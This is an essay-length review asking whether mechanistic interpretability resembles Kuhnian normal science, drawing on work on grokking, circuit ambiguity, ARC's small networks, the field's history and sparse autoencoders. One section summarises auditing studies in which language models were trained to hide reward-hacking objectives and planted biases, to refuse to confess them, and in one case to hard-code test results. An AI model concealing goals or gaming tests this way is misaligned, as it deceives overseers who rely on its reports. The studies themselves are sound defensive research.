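A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so every term peaks at c = a + b (mod p).

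On a clock face with k = 1, each hour is 30°. Ten o'clock is 300°, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87. Three hours is 90°, with cosine 0 and sine 1. Step 2 gives a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which are the cosine and sine of 30°, or one o'clock. In step 3, the answer 1 gets a score of 1, 12 and 2 each get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

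The right answer scores only 0.13 more than the closest wrong answers. With 113 numbers around the circle, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. Extra frequencies widen the margin. Suppose the clock also uses k = 5, so that each hour is 150°. The answer 1 now totals 2, while the answer 2 gets 0.87 from one wave and −0.87 from the other, a total of 0. The best wrong answers, 11 and 3, total only 1. Nanda and colleagues' network mainly used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2 each.

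The team tested this account in several ways. They split the network's input weights into waves and found that only six of the 56 distinct frequencies had any real strength. Later parts of the network used five of those six. The weights that produce the final scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with the remainder making up less than 0.55% of the total size. The formula above, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

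They then removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, which is higher when the network's predictions are worse. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply. Removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the other frequencies had only been adding noise. Keeping only the ten directions in the final layer of units halved the loss, while deleting those ten and keeping the rest raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for a uniform guess among 113 answers. These removals are better evidence than the curve fits, because a formula can match a network's output without describing how the network produces it.

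The account also explained grokking. At each stage of training, the team measured the network's performance using only the five frequencies, and its performance on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the circuit for the clock method gradually formed, but performance on unseen pairs stayed poor. Then the network lost what it had memorised, and performance on unseen pairs jumped. Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, drove these changes, and networks trained without it or a similar rule did not grok.

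Alethea Power and colleagues reported grokking in 2022 without using interpretability, so Nanda and colleagues solved a problem that already puzzled people outside their own programme. On the reading of Kuhn that his text mostly supports, paradigms gain converts by solving such problems. The converts would come from machine learning, though, since people in agent foundations and scalable oversight were not stuck on grokking. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged that the analysis took a great deal of manual work, that their measures apply only to this kind of task, and that they could not predict when the jump would come.

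### From a solved problem to an exemplar

Other researchers soon used modular addition as an exemplar in Kuhn's sense. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) built on Nanda and colleagues' analysis and extended the approach to other group operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studied other modular operations. Not all of these have a known algorithm, which made exact analysis harder, so the paper measured how wave-like the weights were instead. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), later researchers proved that the wave solution maximises the margin between right and wrong answers.

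In February 2026, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* called the task "a canonical problem". It claims to explain how two-layer networks use the waves, why training from random weights produces them, and how grokking unfolds from start to finish. Each group that studied the task treated a new problem as a variation on a solved one, much like the sequence from Galileo's pendulum to Huygens's and Bernoulli's. Checkable answers probably helped, since a newcomer can train the same small network, repeat the analysis and find out whether they have understood it.

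Checkable answers in small models can explain only part of interpretability's reputation as paradigmatic, because some people were already describing it that way in 2022, before Tracr and the modular-addition paper appeared in January 2023. The earlier circuits research was checkable in a looser sense, in that it made predictions that could fail, and that may have been enough to start the reputation.

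In one follow-up, *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, and the results contradicted what people had expected. The standard transformer used the method Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other, whose attention was held constant regardless of the input, used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

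In the Pizza method, the network places the two numbers on a circle and takes the point midway between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network can read the answer from the line on which the midpoint falls. The score at each frequency becomes:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are, and the second is the Clock's score. On a clock face, 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 both give 1, but the first factor is 0.97 for 12 and 1 and only 0.26 for 10 and 3. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle. Every line passes through the centre, so the method gives no answer. The trained network compensated by using several circles with different spacings. Its accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

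This gave Zhong and colleagues a clear test. A Pizza network, unlike a Clock network, should give the right answer a higher score when its inputs are close together. The network with constant attention behaved as the Pizza formula predicts. On isolated circles, that formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. A researcher who knew only the Clock method might have taken 75% as rough confirmation of it. The team saw sharp switches between the two methods as they varied the networks' width and the strength of attention, and some networks used neither method.

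So modular addition offers less ground truth than it seems to, because researchers know the correct sums but have to examine a given network to learn which algorithm it uses to compute them. The episode is still evidence of normal science, because a result contradicted a shared expectation and researchers found where the Clock account failed by using the same tools that had produced it.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (2026) argues that a study of one trained network may describe accidents of that training run. It looks for the parts of a computation that recur in independently trained networks. In modular-addition networks, it reports compact cyclic structures that appear when the network groks. In six language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1, it reports a single direction that governs whether verbs agree with their subjects. If these results hold up, they would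 be better evidence than Olah and colleagues had in 2020 that different networks develop similar circuits.

### One network with thousands of explanations

Zhong and colleagues could tell the Clock from the Pizza because the two make different predictions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for explanations that the field's usual tests cannot tell apart. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They counted 56 formulas for XOR up to a modest level of complexity, such as "at least one, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit in it.

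The researchers began with the common strategy of finding a circuit and then interpreting it. They found 85 different circuits within the network that each computed XOR perfectly when run alone. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit by reading its units as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, more than 45,000 in all.

The opposite strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for where the network implements it. Researchers test each possible placement by changing internal values, much as in activation patching, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The team tried two algorithms and found 159 placements with perfect scores, including at least one for each. Even a perfect score on an intervention test therefore did not show which algorithm the network used.

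As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first strategy. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one either.

XOR may exaggerate the problem. Apart from added noise, it has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has little behaviour to fit, whereas an explanation of Nanda and colleagues' network has to fit 12,769 input pairs. Méloux and colleagues found some support for this, since networks that had to compute several logic gates at once allowed fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that language models may differ, but argue that anyone who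 thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

A field can do normal science without unique explanations. Early researchers on electricity could not determine by experiment whether there was one electric fluid or two, but they continued their work. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. They suggest that researchers could settle for explanations that let them predict and control a network. That would be harder to accept in alignment, where people want to know how a model will act in untested situations, because two explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on untested ones.

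### How small a network has to be

In early 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand neural networks fully. The largest network ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC has also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but has not succeeded.

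ARC has an unusually strict standard for explanations. An explanation must let someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples and counting its mistakes. For full understanding, the coincidences that the calculation leaves unexplained, measured in bits, should also total no more than the bits of optimisation used to select the network.

The networks read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. One with 10 parameters handles lists of two. ARC showed that the difference between its two output scores always has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients depend on the region the inputs fall in. In most regions the answer is always right, but in two regions it is right as long as a₀ and a₁ are equal, and they match to about one part in 2,048. ARC used this to calculate an error rate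 of one in 2π × 2,048, or about 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The explanation used about 40 bits of surprising facts, and ARC thinks training plausibly had to supply about 40 bits. The near-equality of the coefficients accounted for 22 of the bits in the explanation.

The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found some units that track the largest number so far and others that do the same but leave out one position. Using this idea, ARC built a network by hand that has more hidden units than the original and is right 99% of the time. But 11 of the trained network's 16 hidden units remained largely unexplained, and ARC could not calculate the network's accuracy as efficiently as it can be estimated by testing random examples. ARC would regard doing so as a major breakthrough.

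The hand-built network shows how much standards for understanding vary. Olah and colleagues treated their hand-built curve detectors as evidence that they understood the originals, while ARC built a network more accurate than the original and still says it does not understand the original. Nanda and colleagues say they fully reverse-engineered a network with about 226,000 weights, which doesn't contradict ARC's figure of 32 because the two groups mean different things by understanding. But Kuhn's puzzles need rules about what counts as a solution, and ARC itself blames "lingering philosophical confusion" about explanation for the neglect of problems like these.

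ARC thinks that even researchers who want complete explanations have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models and too much into partly understanding enormous ones. If so, much of the field's work is on models where answers are hardest to check, which weakens the idea that small, checkable problems keep the field unified.

### Hidden properties in large models

Researchers can create a partial answer key for a large model by training a property into it and asking others to find that property. In work published in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to pursue an objective related to reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how training measures success. They also trained the model to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three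 found it.

An experiment of this kind needs skilled people, and the same people cannot repeat it once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the people with an AI agent and the single model with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. For each behaviour, the team trained some models on sample conversations that display it and others on invented documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess.

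The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target model and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which needs no access to the target model's internals, used a separate model to write many varied fragments of text for the target to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0%.

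Tools that read or altered activations did worse. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models given the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a small number of active features, gave little benefit overall. They helped with one model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent identified that bias in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, and in 15 with the text-continuation tool.

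The weakness was partly due to the agent. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of competitive programming problems, an obvious lead, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human specialist might have done better with the same output, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this.

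The benchmark makes it harder to credit interpretability's reputation to checkable answers in general. When a behaviour has been planted in a model, anyone can check their findings against it, including people who study the model only from the outside, and here the outside methods scored higher. Interpretability's more distinctive advantage is that researchers can partly check claims about mechanisms, though so far mainly in compiled programs and very small networks.

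Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's representations, while a tendency that emerged during ordinary training might be more spread out. The agent's success also depended heavily on how the team planted the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, and tools that helped it with easy models often made it do worse on hard ones. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group, if any, resembles the models that auditors will have to examine.

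## Whether inherited methods and machine learning's institutions explain it

Full access and checkable answers are facts about the networks that interpretability researchers study. The difference between interpretability and other alignment agendas could also lie in the researchers. They may have inherited another field's methods, or they may look like normal scientists because a large, well-organised profession can read, review and fund their work.

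### What interpretability took from neuroscience

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that interpretability has always been paradigmatic, rather than becoming so around 2022 as some people think. His reason is that it took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from two older fields, computational neuroscience and connectionism. Computational neuroscience uses mathematics and computer models to work out what brains compute. Connectionism is a school of cognitive science that explains thought as the activity of networks of simple units. Sharkey calls his post vague and handwavy, but his list of borrowings is fairly specific.

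The most basic concept that interpretability borrowed is that networks represent things. Connectionists also held that a representation can be spread over many neurons, and that several representations can be added together in the same neurons, an idea Sharkey traces to a 1990 paper by Paul Smolensky. Neuroscientists studying vision contributed the idea of a hierarchy, in which the brain builds representations of abstract things from representations of simpler ones.

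The methods also closely match those of neuroscience. To find out what a unit does, interpretability researchers collect the inputs that activate it most, which is basically how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied single neurons in 1959. Switching off part of a network resembles burning or cooling part of a brain. Sparse autoencoders belong to a family of techniques that Bruno Olshausen and David Field were using in neuroscience by 1996.

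Sharkey thinks neuroscience and interpretability often share standards as well. In both fields, showing that a single neuron does something interesting counts as a contribution. Neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump in 2021.

If this is right, interpretability researchers had exemplars and instruments from the start and never needed to agree on new ones. But it is unclear how much they learned from neuroscientists. Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", says he knows little about neuroscience. Interpretability researchers also spent years puzzling over units that respond to several unrelated things, which they call polysemantic. Neuroscientists had described such neurons since perhaps 1998, under the name "mixed selectivity". Sharkey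 calls the delay a curious deviation from what neuroscientists already believed. It suggests that interpretability researchers rediscovered some of the ideas he lists rather than inherited them, though he guesses that knowing more neuroscience would not have saved them a huge amount of time.

A commenter with a background in neuroscience, responding to *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, doubted that the ideas belong to neuroscience in particular. Most of them date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped much more than they do now. Some of the methods are also too general to show that they came from any one field, since turning something up or down and seeing what changes is about the most basic experiment in science. The commenter concluded that computational neuroscience is the best candidate for interpretability's paradigm if you rule out machine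 learning, but considered that a low bar.

Sharkey says it is subjective which field interpretability belongs to, and that people who see it as a branch of machine learning could "very validly" call it preparadigmatic. Interpretability researchers have had to fight other machine learning researchers for recognition, and they are still trying to establish facts, concepts and practices that the wider profession accepts. Because Sharkey concedes this, his claim is compatible with the 2020 complaint by Olah and colleagues, which described how interpretability looked from inside computer science.

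Adam Shai, who studies the structure of representations in neural networks, agreed with much of the post but was more pessimistic about the inherited methods. Sharkey blames the slow progress of computational neuroscience on the difficulty of experimenting on brains, but Shai thinks neuroscientists also lack the right framework. As weak evidence, he points out that for several years researchers have had an intelligent system that is easy to experiment on, and can see how far the inherited approach has taken them. Sharkey replied that the framework may be wrong, but that he probably thinks current ideas are closer to the right one than Shai does.

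Shai also asked what practical difference it makes whether interpretability has no paradigm or a poor one, and Sharkey was not sure that the answer should change what anyone does. Shai suspected that people who call the field preparadigmatic mostly mean that it has no good paradigm. Another commenter, TsviBT, objected that people use "preparadigmatic" to say that a field has no remotely satisfactory way to start on the parts that matter, and asked what word Sharkey would use instead. This dispute is partly about vocabulary, but it also shows the limits of the inheritance argument, because researchers can inherit a full set of methods without any assurance that those methods can solve their problems, and Kuhn's puzzles require that assurance.

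Inheritance also does little to distinguish interpretability from other agendas. Agent foundations researchers use decision theory, probability theory and mathematical logic, which are at least as well established as computational neuroscience, and evaluators took benchmarks from machine learning. So what people inherit probably matters more than whether they inherit anything. For example, interpretability researchers can collect the inputs that most activate a unit in a new network on the day they get it, but a theorem from decision theory doesn't come with a procedure for producing new observations of agents.

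### The backing of machine learning researchers

In the 2022 exchange that contrasted interpretability with agent foundations, the respondent gave a different explanation. They agreed that interpretability was paradigmatic, but said this was because machine learning researchers supported it. Those researchers also supported work on biased datasets, although a few years earlier it had been a strange topic that could end a machine learning career. Agent foundations and iterated amplification lacked this support, but the respondent called them paradigmatic too, within the overlapping communities of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and rationalists, who gather around the forum LessWrong.

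Kuhn would accept part of this, since he held that a paradigm belongs primarily to a group of practitioners. The explanation is also plausible given how academics work. A machine learning researcher can read a paper about a circuit, rerun its code, review it for a conference and hire its author. Far fewer people can do the same for a theorem about an agent that reasons about itself. Outsiders might easily conclude that only interpretability is a science, because they hear about it from a large profession and about the other agenda from a forum.

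But this makes "paradigmatic" mean little more than "popular with some group". A group can be enthusiastic about a topic without agreeing on any puzzles, and the 2022 reply gave no way to distinguish shared enthusiasm from shared puzzles.

The dates also fit the institutional explanation poorly. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, a history of how the word came into use, report that until mid-2023 people shared most mechanistic interpretability research on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely on preprint servers or in academic venues. Some people in alignment argued against publishing it, in case it helped others build dangerous AI. So in 2022 the field had little formal support from the machine learning profession. Informal support may have been stronger, because the best-known interpretability researchers worked at OpenAI and Anthropic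 and were machine learning researchers themselves.

### Venues, tools and numbers of people

Formal support for interpretability has grown since. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest conferences, hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024, and researchers in New England started a regional workshop series the same year. Language researchers had already started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. It immediately became one of the most popular workshops at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for research on language processing. In 2020 the ACL added a track on interpretability and analysis to its main conference.

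Publication counts show fast growth from almost nothing. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. They explain that these numbers are far too low because the database leaves out blogs and forums and the search misses papers that don't use the phrase.

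The same database lists 1,963 publications from 2024 on explainable AI, about 85 times as many, though part of the difference comes from the search terms. This broader field tries to explain the decisions of AI systems, often by scoring which parts of an input mattered most. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that it has no universally accepted definitions and that researchers have proposed several ways of classifying its methods. This lack of agreement in a field with so many more publications is hard to reconcile with the idea that backing and an audience are enough to make a field paradigmatic.

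Interpretability researchers also share many of their tools. In 2024 the non-profit EleutherAI released sparse autoencoders for every layer of Llama 3 8B, so that anyone could study the model's features without paying to train their own. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research's annual survey of who is working on what, lists several more releases from that year, including open-source tools for tracing circuits, a toolkit for vision and video models, and two benchmarks (SAEBench for sparse autoencoders and MIB for interpretability methods in general).

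Newcomers to interpretability can also get training through the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS). According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, it has been a key route into the field since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Agent foundations has a smaller equivalent, the Dovetail fellowship, so having a training programme does not by itself distinguish interpretability from agent foundations.

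The number of people does separate them. Arb Research estimated full-time staff for many areas of research and listed some of each area's papers and posts from the year:

| Area | Agenda it belongs to or is close to | Estimated full-time staff | Papers and posts listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Interpretability | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding, including sparse autoencoders | Interpretability | 50–100 | 44 |
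| Monitoring concepts inside models | Interpretability | 50–100 | 11 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions | Agent foundations | 1–10 | 10 |
| Tiling agents | Agent foundations | 1–10 | 4 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Agent foundations | 3 | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Scalable oversight | 2–20 | 4 |
| AIs supervising the improvement of AIs | Scalable oversight | 1–10 | 8 |

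Pragmatic interpretability applies simple tools to immediate safety problems without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. Tiling agents is the study of agents that modify themselves while keeping their goals. The learning-theoretic agenda is an attempt to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker model supervises a stronger one.

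Even the lowest estimate for reverse engineering is five times the highest estimate for weak-to-strong generalisation and ten times the highest for natural abstractions. The rows cannot be added up to give a total for each agenda, because many people work in more than one area. The estimates are also rough, as the reviewers say they specialise in almost none of the areas and spent only about two hours on each. More importantly, they say they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that people can already write papers about. Agendas without agreed problems are therefore likely to look smaller than they are.

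Interpretability is not unusually large, however. Arb Research put the number of people who adjust models' behaviour by further training at more than 500, "in some sense". Evaluators also publish at a similar rate to interpretability researchers. The survey's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 34 papers on testing capabilities, 13 on testing autonomy and 11 on testing whether models understand their own situation. So the number of papers can't explain why people might think interpretability is more of a science than evaluations.

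### Two communities with the same models

The history of language processing is close to a controlled comparison. Language-processing researchers had full access to their networks and were analysing them by 2016, years before the mechanistic community turned to language. They looked for grammar in the activations of language models, linked single neurons to sentiment or syntax, and studied which words a model attends to. They also intervened on models to test causal explanations. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit two groups with first applying activation patching to neural networks, both in 2020.

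The mechanistic community, by contrast, began with image models. Olah introduced the word "mechanistic" in 2020 to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an image classifier's decision. Saliency maps were then the main way to interpret image models, but many researchers had started to doubt them. Machine learning was still mostly about images. An analysis of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning found that over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Circuits were therefore new to Olah's audience.

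In 2021 the circuits researchers, by then at Anthropic, switched from image models to language models. They then described induction heads, pairs of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Given the letters "ABABA", one head helps another find what followed earlier occurrences of "A", and the model predicts "B". Language researchers had already catalogued individual heads with predictable behaviour, so the analysis of how heads work together was an advance for them too. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the circuits researchers' aims and methods otherwise directly continued what language researchers were already doing.

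The two groups stayed apart anyway, reading and writing for different venues. Many of the newcomers came from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, and joined because they thought advanced AI might threaten human survival. Popular introductions to the subject often start their account of earlier work on language models in 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could finish one without learning that the older literature existed. In a widely read 2022 guide, Neel Nanda wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste rather than giving a strict technical definition. He classed activation patching as mechanistic, but not a well-known study that used it to edit facts stored in a model.

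When the newcomers began to publish at academic conferences in 2023, some language researchers complained publicly that they were reinventing existing tools. One of them, Yonatan Belinkov, said a paper on controlling models through their representations had ignored about five years of relevant work. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also report the newcomers' view that detailed accounts of mechanisms offered deeper insight than earlier methods. They think the clash eventually led both groups to re-examine and combine their methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe are more cautious, reporting that many language researchers now call their work mechanistic too, but that the two groups still prefer different venues.

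Access to networks does not easily explain this history, because both groups had it. Methods cannot explain much of the separation either, because they overlapped heavily. The mechanistic community's additions were largely social: a name, a motive, its own places to publish and new sources of money. If alignment researchers formed their picture of interpretability from this community, part of interpretability's reputation reflects how visible and cohesive the community was.

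The history also weakens interpretability's claim to one of the five markers, cumulative results. Later work within the mechanistic community clearly built on earlier work, but a field is less cumulative than it looks from inside if its members rediscover results that colleagues published a few years earlier using the same models. Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the perspective of the older tradition, in which both had published, and it is easy to call a new result a rediscovery in hindsight. But they cite many specific precedents.

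The older tradition seems to have had several of the markers already. Its researchers shared an instrument, the probe, a small classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. They also developed standards for using probes, introducing baselines and simpler probes after finding that, in badly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. These language researchers worked without circuits or the word "mechanistic", which suggests that these features of normal science come from studying networks' internals and do not depend on one community's culture.

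### Collins and research equipment

The sociologist Randall Collins proposed an explanation of scientific agreement that combines tools and communities. In his 1994 article *Why the Social Sciences Won't Become High-Consensus, Rapid-Discovery Science*, he asked why natural scientists soon agree on most results and move on, while sociologists keep arguing about fundamentals. He thought the difference was that the natural sciences had a lineage of research equipment, which the social sciences mostly lacked. He did not think it was data collection or mathematics, because social scientists use both.

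Collins argued that agreement among scientists is largely a by-product of rapid discovery. Someone modifies a device that already works, and the new version shows people things nobody has seen before. Other researchers who want to make discoveries then get hold of the device and modify it again. Telescopes and microscopes, for example, both developed out of the craft of making lenses. The interesting work soon moves elsewhere, and researchers leave many of their old disputes unsettled. They also come to take earlier results for granted, partly because the next device depends on them. Collins expected the social sciences to remain without this agreement unless they acquired equipment of this kind, and he named artificial intelligence as one possible source.

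Collins was not writing about interpretability, so applying his thesis to it is an inference. But some of its tools do form lineages. The clearest is a series of methods called lenses, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka survey. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens. A language model ends by multiplying its internal numbers by a matrix, W_out, to give every word in its vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the numbers at an earlier layer:

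z_ℓ = W_out h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the model's internal state at layer ℓ, and z_ℓ is the list of scores. The highest-scoring words show roughly what the model would output if it stopped at that layer. This works only to the extent that earlier layers encode information the same way as the last one, so other researchers built the tuned lens, which uses a trained conversion for each layer. Others built a future lens, which predicts words further ahead, and versions for translation-style models and image generators.

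Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens of 2026 fits the same pattern. Leaving aside a rescaling step, its formula adds the averaged matrix J_ℓ:

z_ℓ = W_out J_ℓ h_ℓ

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, this is just the logit lens.

These tools also gave researchers new things to study, as Collins's account requires. One group used the logit lens to investigate whether Llama 2 works partly in English when its prompt is in another language, and another used it to find that a model was doing simple arithmetic on its internal vectors.

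Researchers have also built on activation patching. They applied it to GPT-2 in 2020, and by 2022 they had developed path patching, which tests particular routes through the network. In 2023 an algorithm called ACDC automated much of the search for circuits by patching one part of the network after another and discarding those that made little difference.

Collins's account fits the timing better than access does. Access did not change between 2020 and 2022, but researchers gained more tools, and these worked on the language models that people had started to care about. The account also explains how language researchers and the newcomers could disagree about credit and definitions while using and extending much the same tools.

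Interpretability fits Collins's account less well on consensus. Collins expects researchers to leave old disputes behind, but Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the newer community repeating earlier ones, such as whether correlations are good enough evidence and whether researchers should look for simple features or complex subnetworks. Critics who once asked whether a model uses the information a probe finds now ask the same about what sparse autoencoders find. Interpretability researchers seem to make discoveries rapidly without all the agreement Collins expects, probably because it is harder for them to tell whether a tool is showing something real. An astronomer who doubted a telescope could point it at a distant building and then walk over to check, but nobody can yet independently check most features found in a large language model.

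Evaluations research also has a lineage of equipment. Every new language model gives evaluators new behaviour to test, and they reuse and modify one another's test suites. Collins's thesis would therefore predict fast discovery in evaluations. It gives a clearer reason why discovery would be slower in agent foundations, whose researchers work mostly with definitions and proofs.

### Whether popularity is a cause or an effect

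People may have moved into interpretability because it had problems they could solve. The workshops, software and large numbers of staff would then be effects of whatever made the problems solvable, and citing them as an explanation would mistake effects for causes.

Some of the history supports this. The circuits papers and the discovery of induction heads came before the mechanistic workshops at academic conferences. After Anthropic reported promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, researchers elsewhere published many follow-up papers. The funding record also supports it. Arb Research lists Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, as a supporter of both sparse coding and the learning-theoretic agenda, but it estimates that 50 to 100 people work on the first and three on the second. The sums may have been very different, and AI companies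 pay for much interpretability research themselves. Still, agent foundations remained small even though it had sympathetic donors and an enthusiastic community before mechanistic interpretability had a name.

Other parts of the history suggest that popularity also had its own effects. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the spread of the label among language researchers mainly by incentives: students need advisers, and funders need people to give grants to. Charities connected with effective altruism had given millions to mechanistic interpretability, and student societies at elite universities were discussing it. Language researchers could adopt the new name without changing the problems they worked on, so the difficulty of those problems can't explain the switch. Some donors and newcomers also arrived because they feared advanced AI and so had a reason to want interpretability to succeed, but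 their arrival isn't evidence that it will.

The two effects probably reinforce each other. Solvable problems attract people, some of whom build tools that make the next problems easier, as EleutherAI did by releasing its sparse autoencoders. This could turn a small initial advantage into a large one, and would make current staff numbers a poor guide to how much the agendas differed at the start. But something has to start the process, and the example of explainable AI suggests that an audience is not enough to do so.

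A better test may come if alignment as a whole turns away from interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some alignment researchers already question its value, and that in that case interpretability would probably lose some researchers and could lose some funding. They expect others to carry on, because machine learning researchers also want to understand the tools they use. If research continued on the same problems with the same tools, that would suggest that machine learning's support was enough to sustain it. If it broke up again into saliency maps, user studies and separate schools of probing, much of the apparent agreement would turn out to have depended on the alignment community's money and concerns.

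## The case that interpretability is not yet normal science

Many people who know interpretability well doubt that it resembles normal science, and if it doesn't, there is no resemblance for full access, checkable answers and inherited methods to explain. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, report that people often describe the field as preparadigmatic, because several foundational problems remain open and its methods have been seriously criticized. They think philosophers could help with questions that researchers tend to treat as purely empirical, such as how to divide a network into parts and what a feature is.

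In 2024 an interpretability researcher published a forum post that gave the field's best candidates for a paradigm marks out of five for how well supported they are, how many cases they cover, and how easily later researchers can build on them. The highest marks (4.5, 5 and 5) went to Anthropic's 2021 mathematical description of transformers, which breaks their computation into simpler and nearly linear parts. But the researcher thought it worked at too low a level, like a full account of an organism's chemistry when the question is whether the organism has goals.

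The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space, scored 2 for coverage and 2 for building on. A failed search for such a direction might be due to poor data, an unsuitable model, or a property that the network represents in some other way, so people mostly use the hypothesis to explain successes afterwards. Superposition scored higher, with 3, 4 and 5, but the main evidence for it, that single units respond to unrelated things, could have other causes.

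These marks are one person's, from a post its author called rough, but they show the most rigorous candidate to be the least informative about the questions alignment researchers care about. TsviBT made much the same objection to Sharkey, that the field has no satisfactory way to start on the parts that matter. Sparse autoencoders are the best test of this objection because they were the field's main attempt to get from rigorous descriptions of networks to meaningful ones.

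### How sparse autoencoders work

If a network represents more features than it has units, no single unit will correspond to one feature. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the features by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list, which researchers call a dictionary. It has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

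Here x is the list of activations at one position in the text. The first step turns x into a much longer list, f, with one number for each feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be inactive. The second step adds up the directions of the active features to get x̂, an approximation of x. In Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, x contains 3,584 numbers, and the autoencoders Google DeepMind released for it have between about 16,000 and a million features.

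Training adjusts the weights to minimise this quantity:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. After training, they look at the texts that activate a feature most and describe what the texts have in common, or ask a language model to do so.

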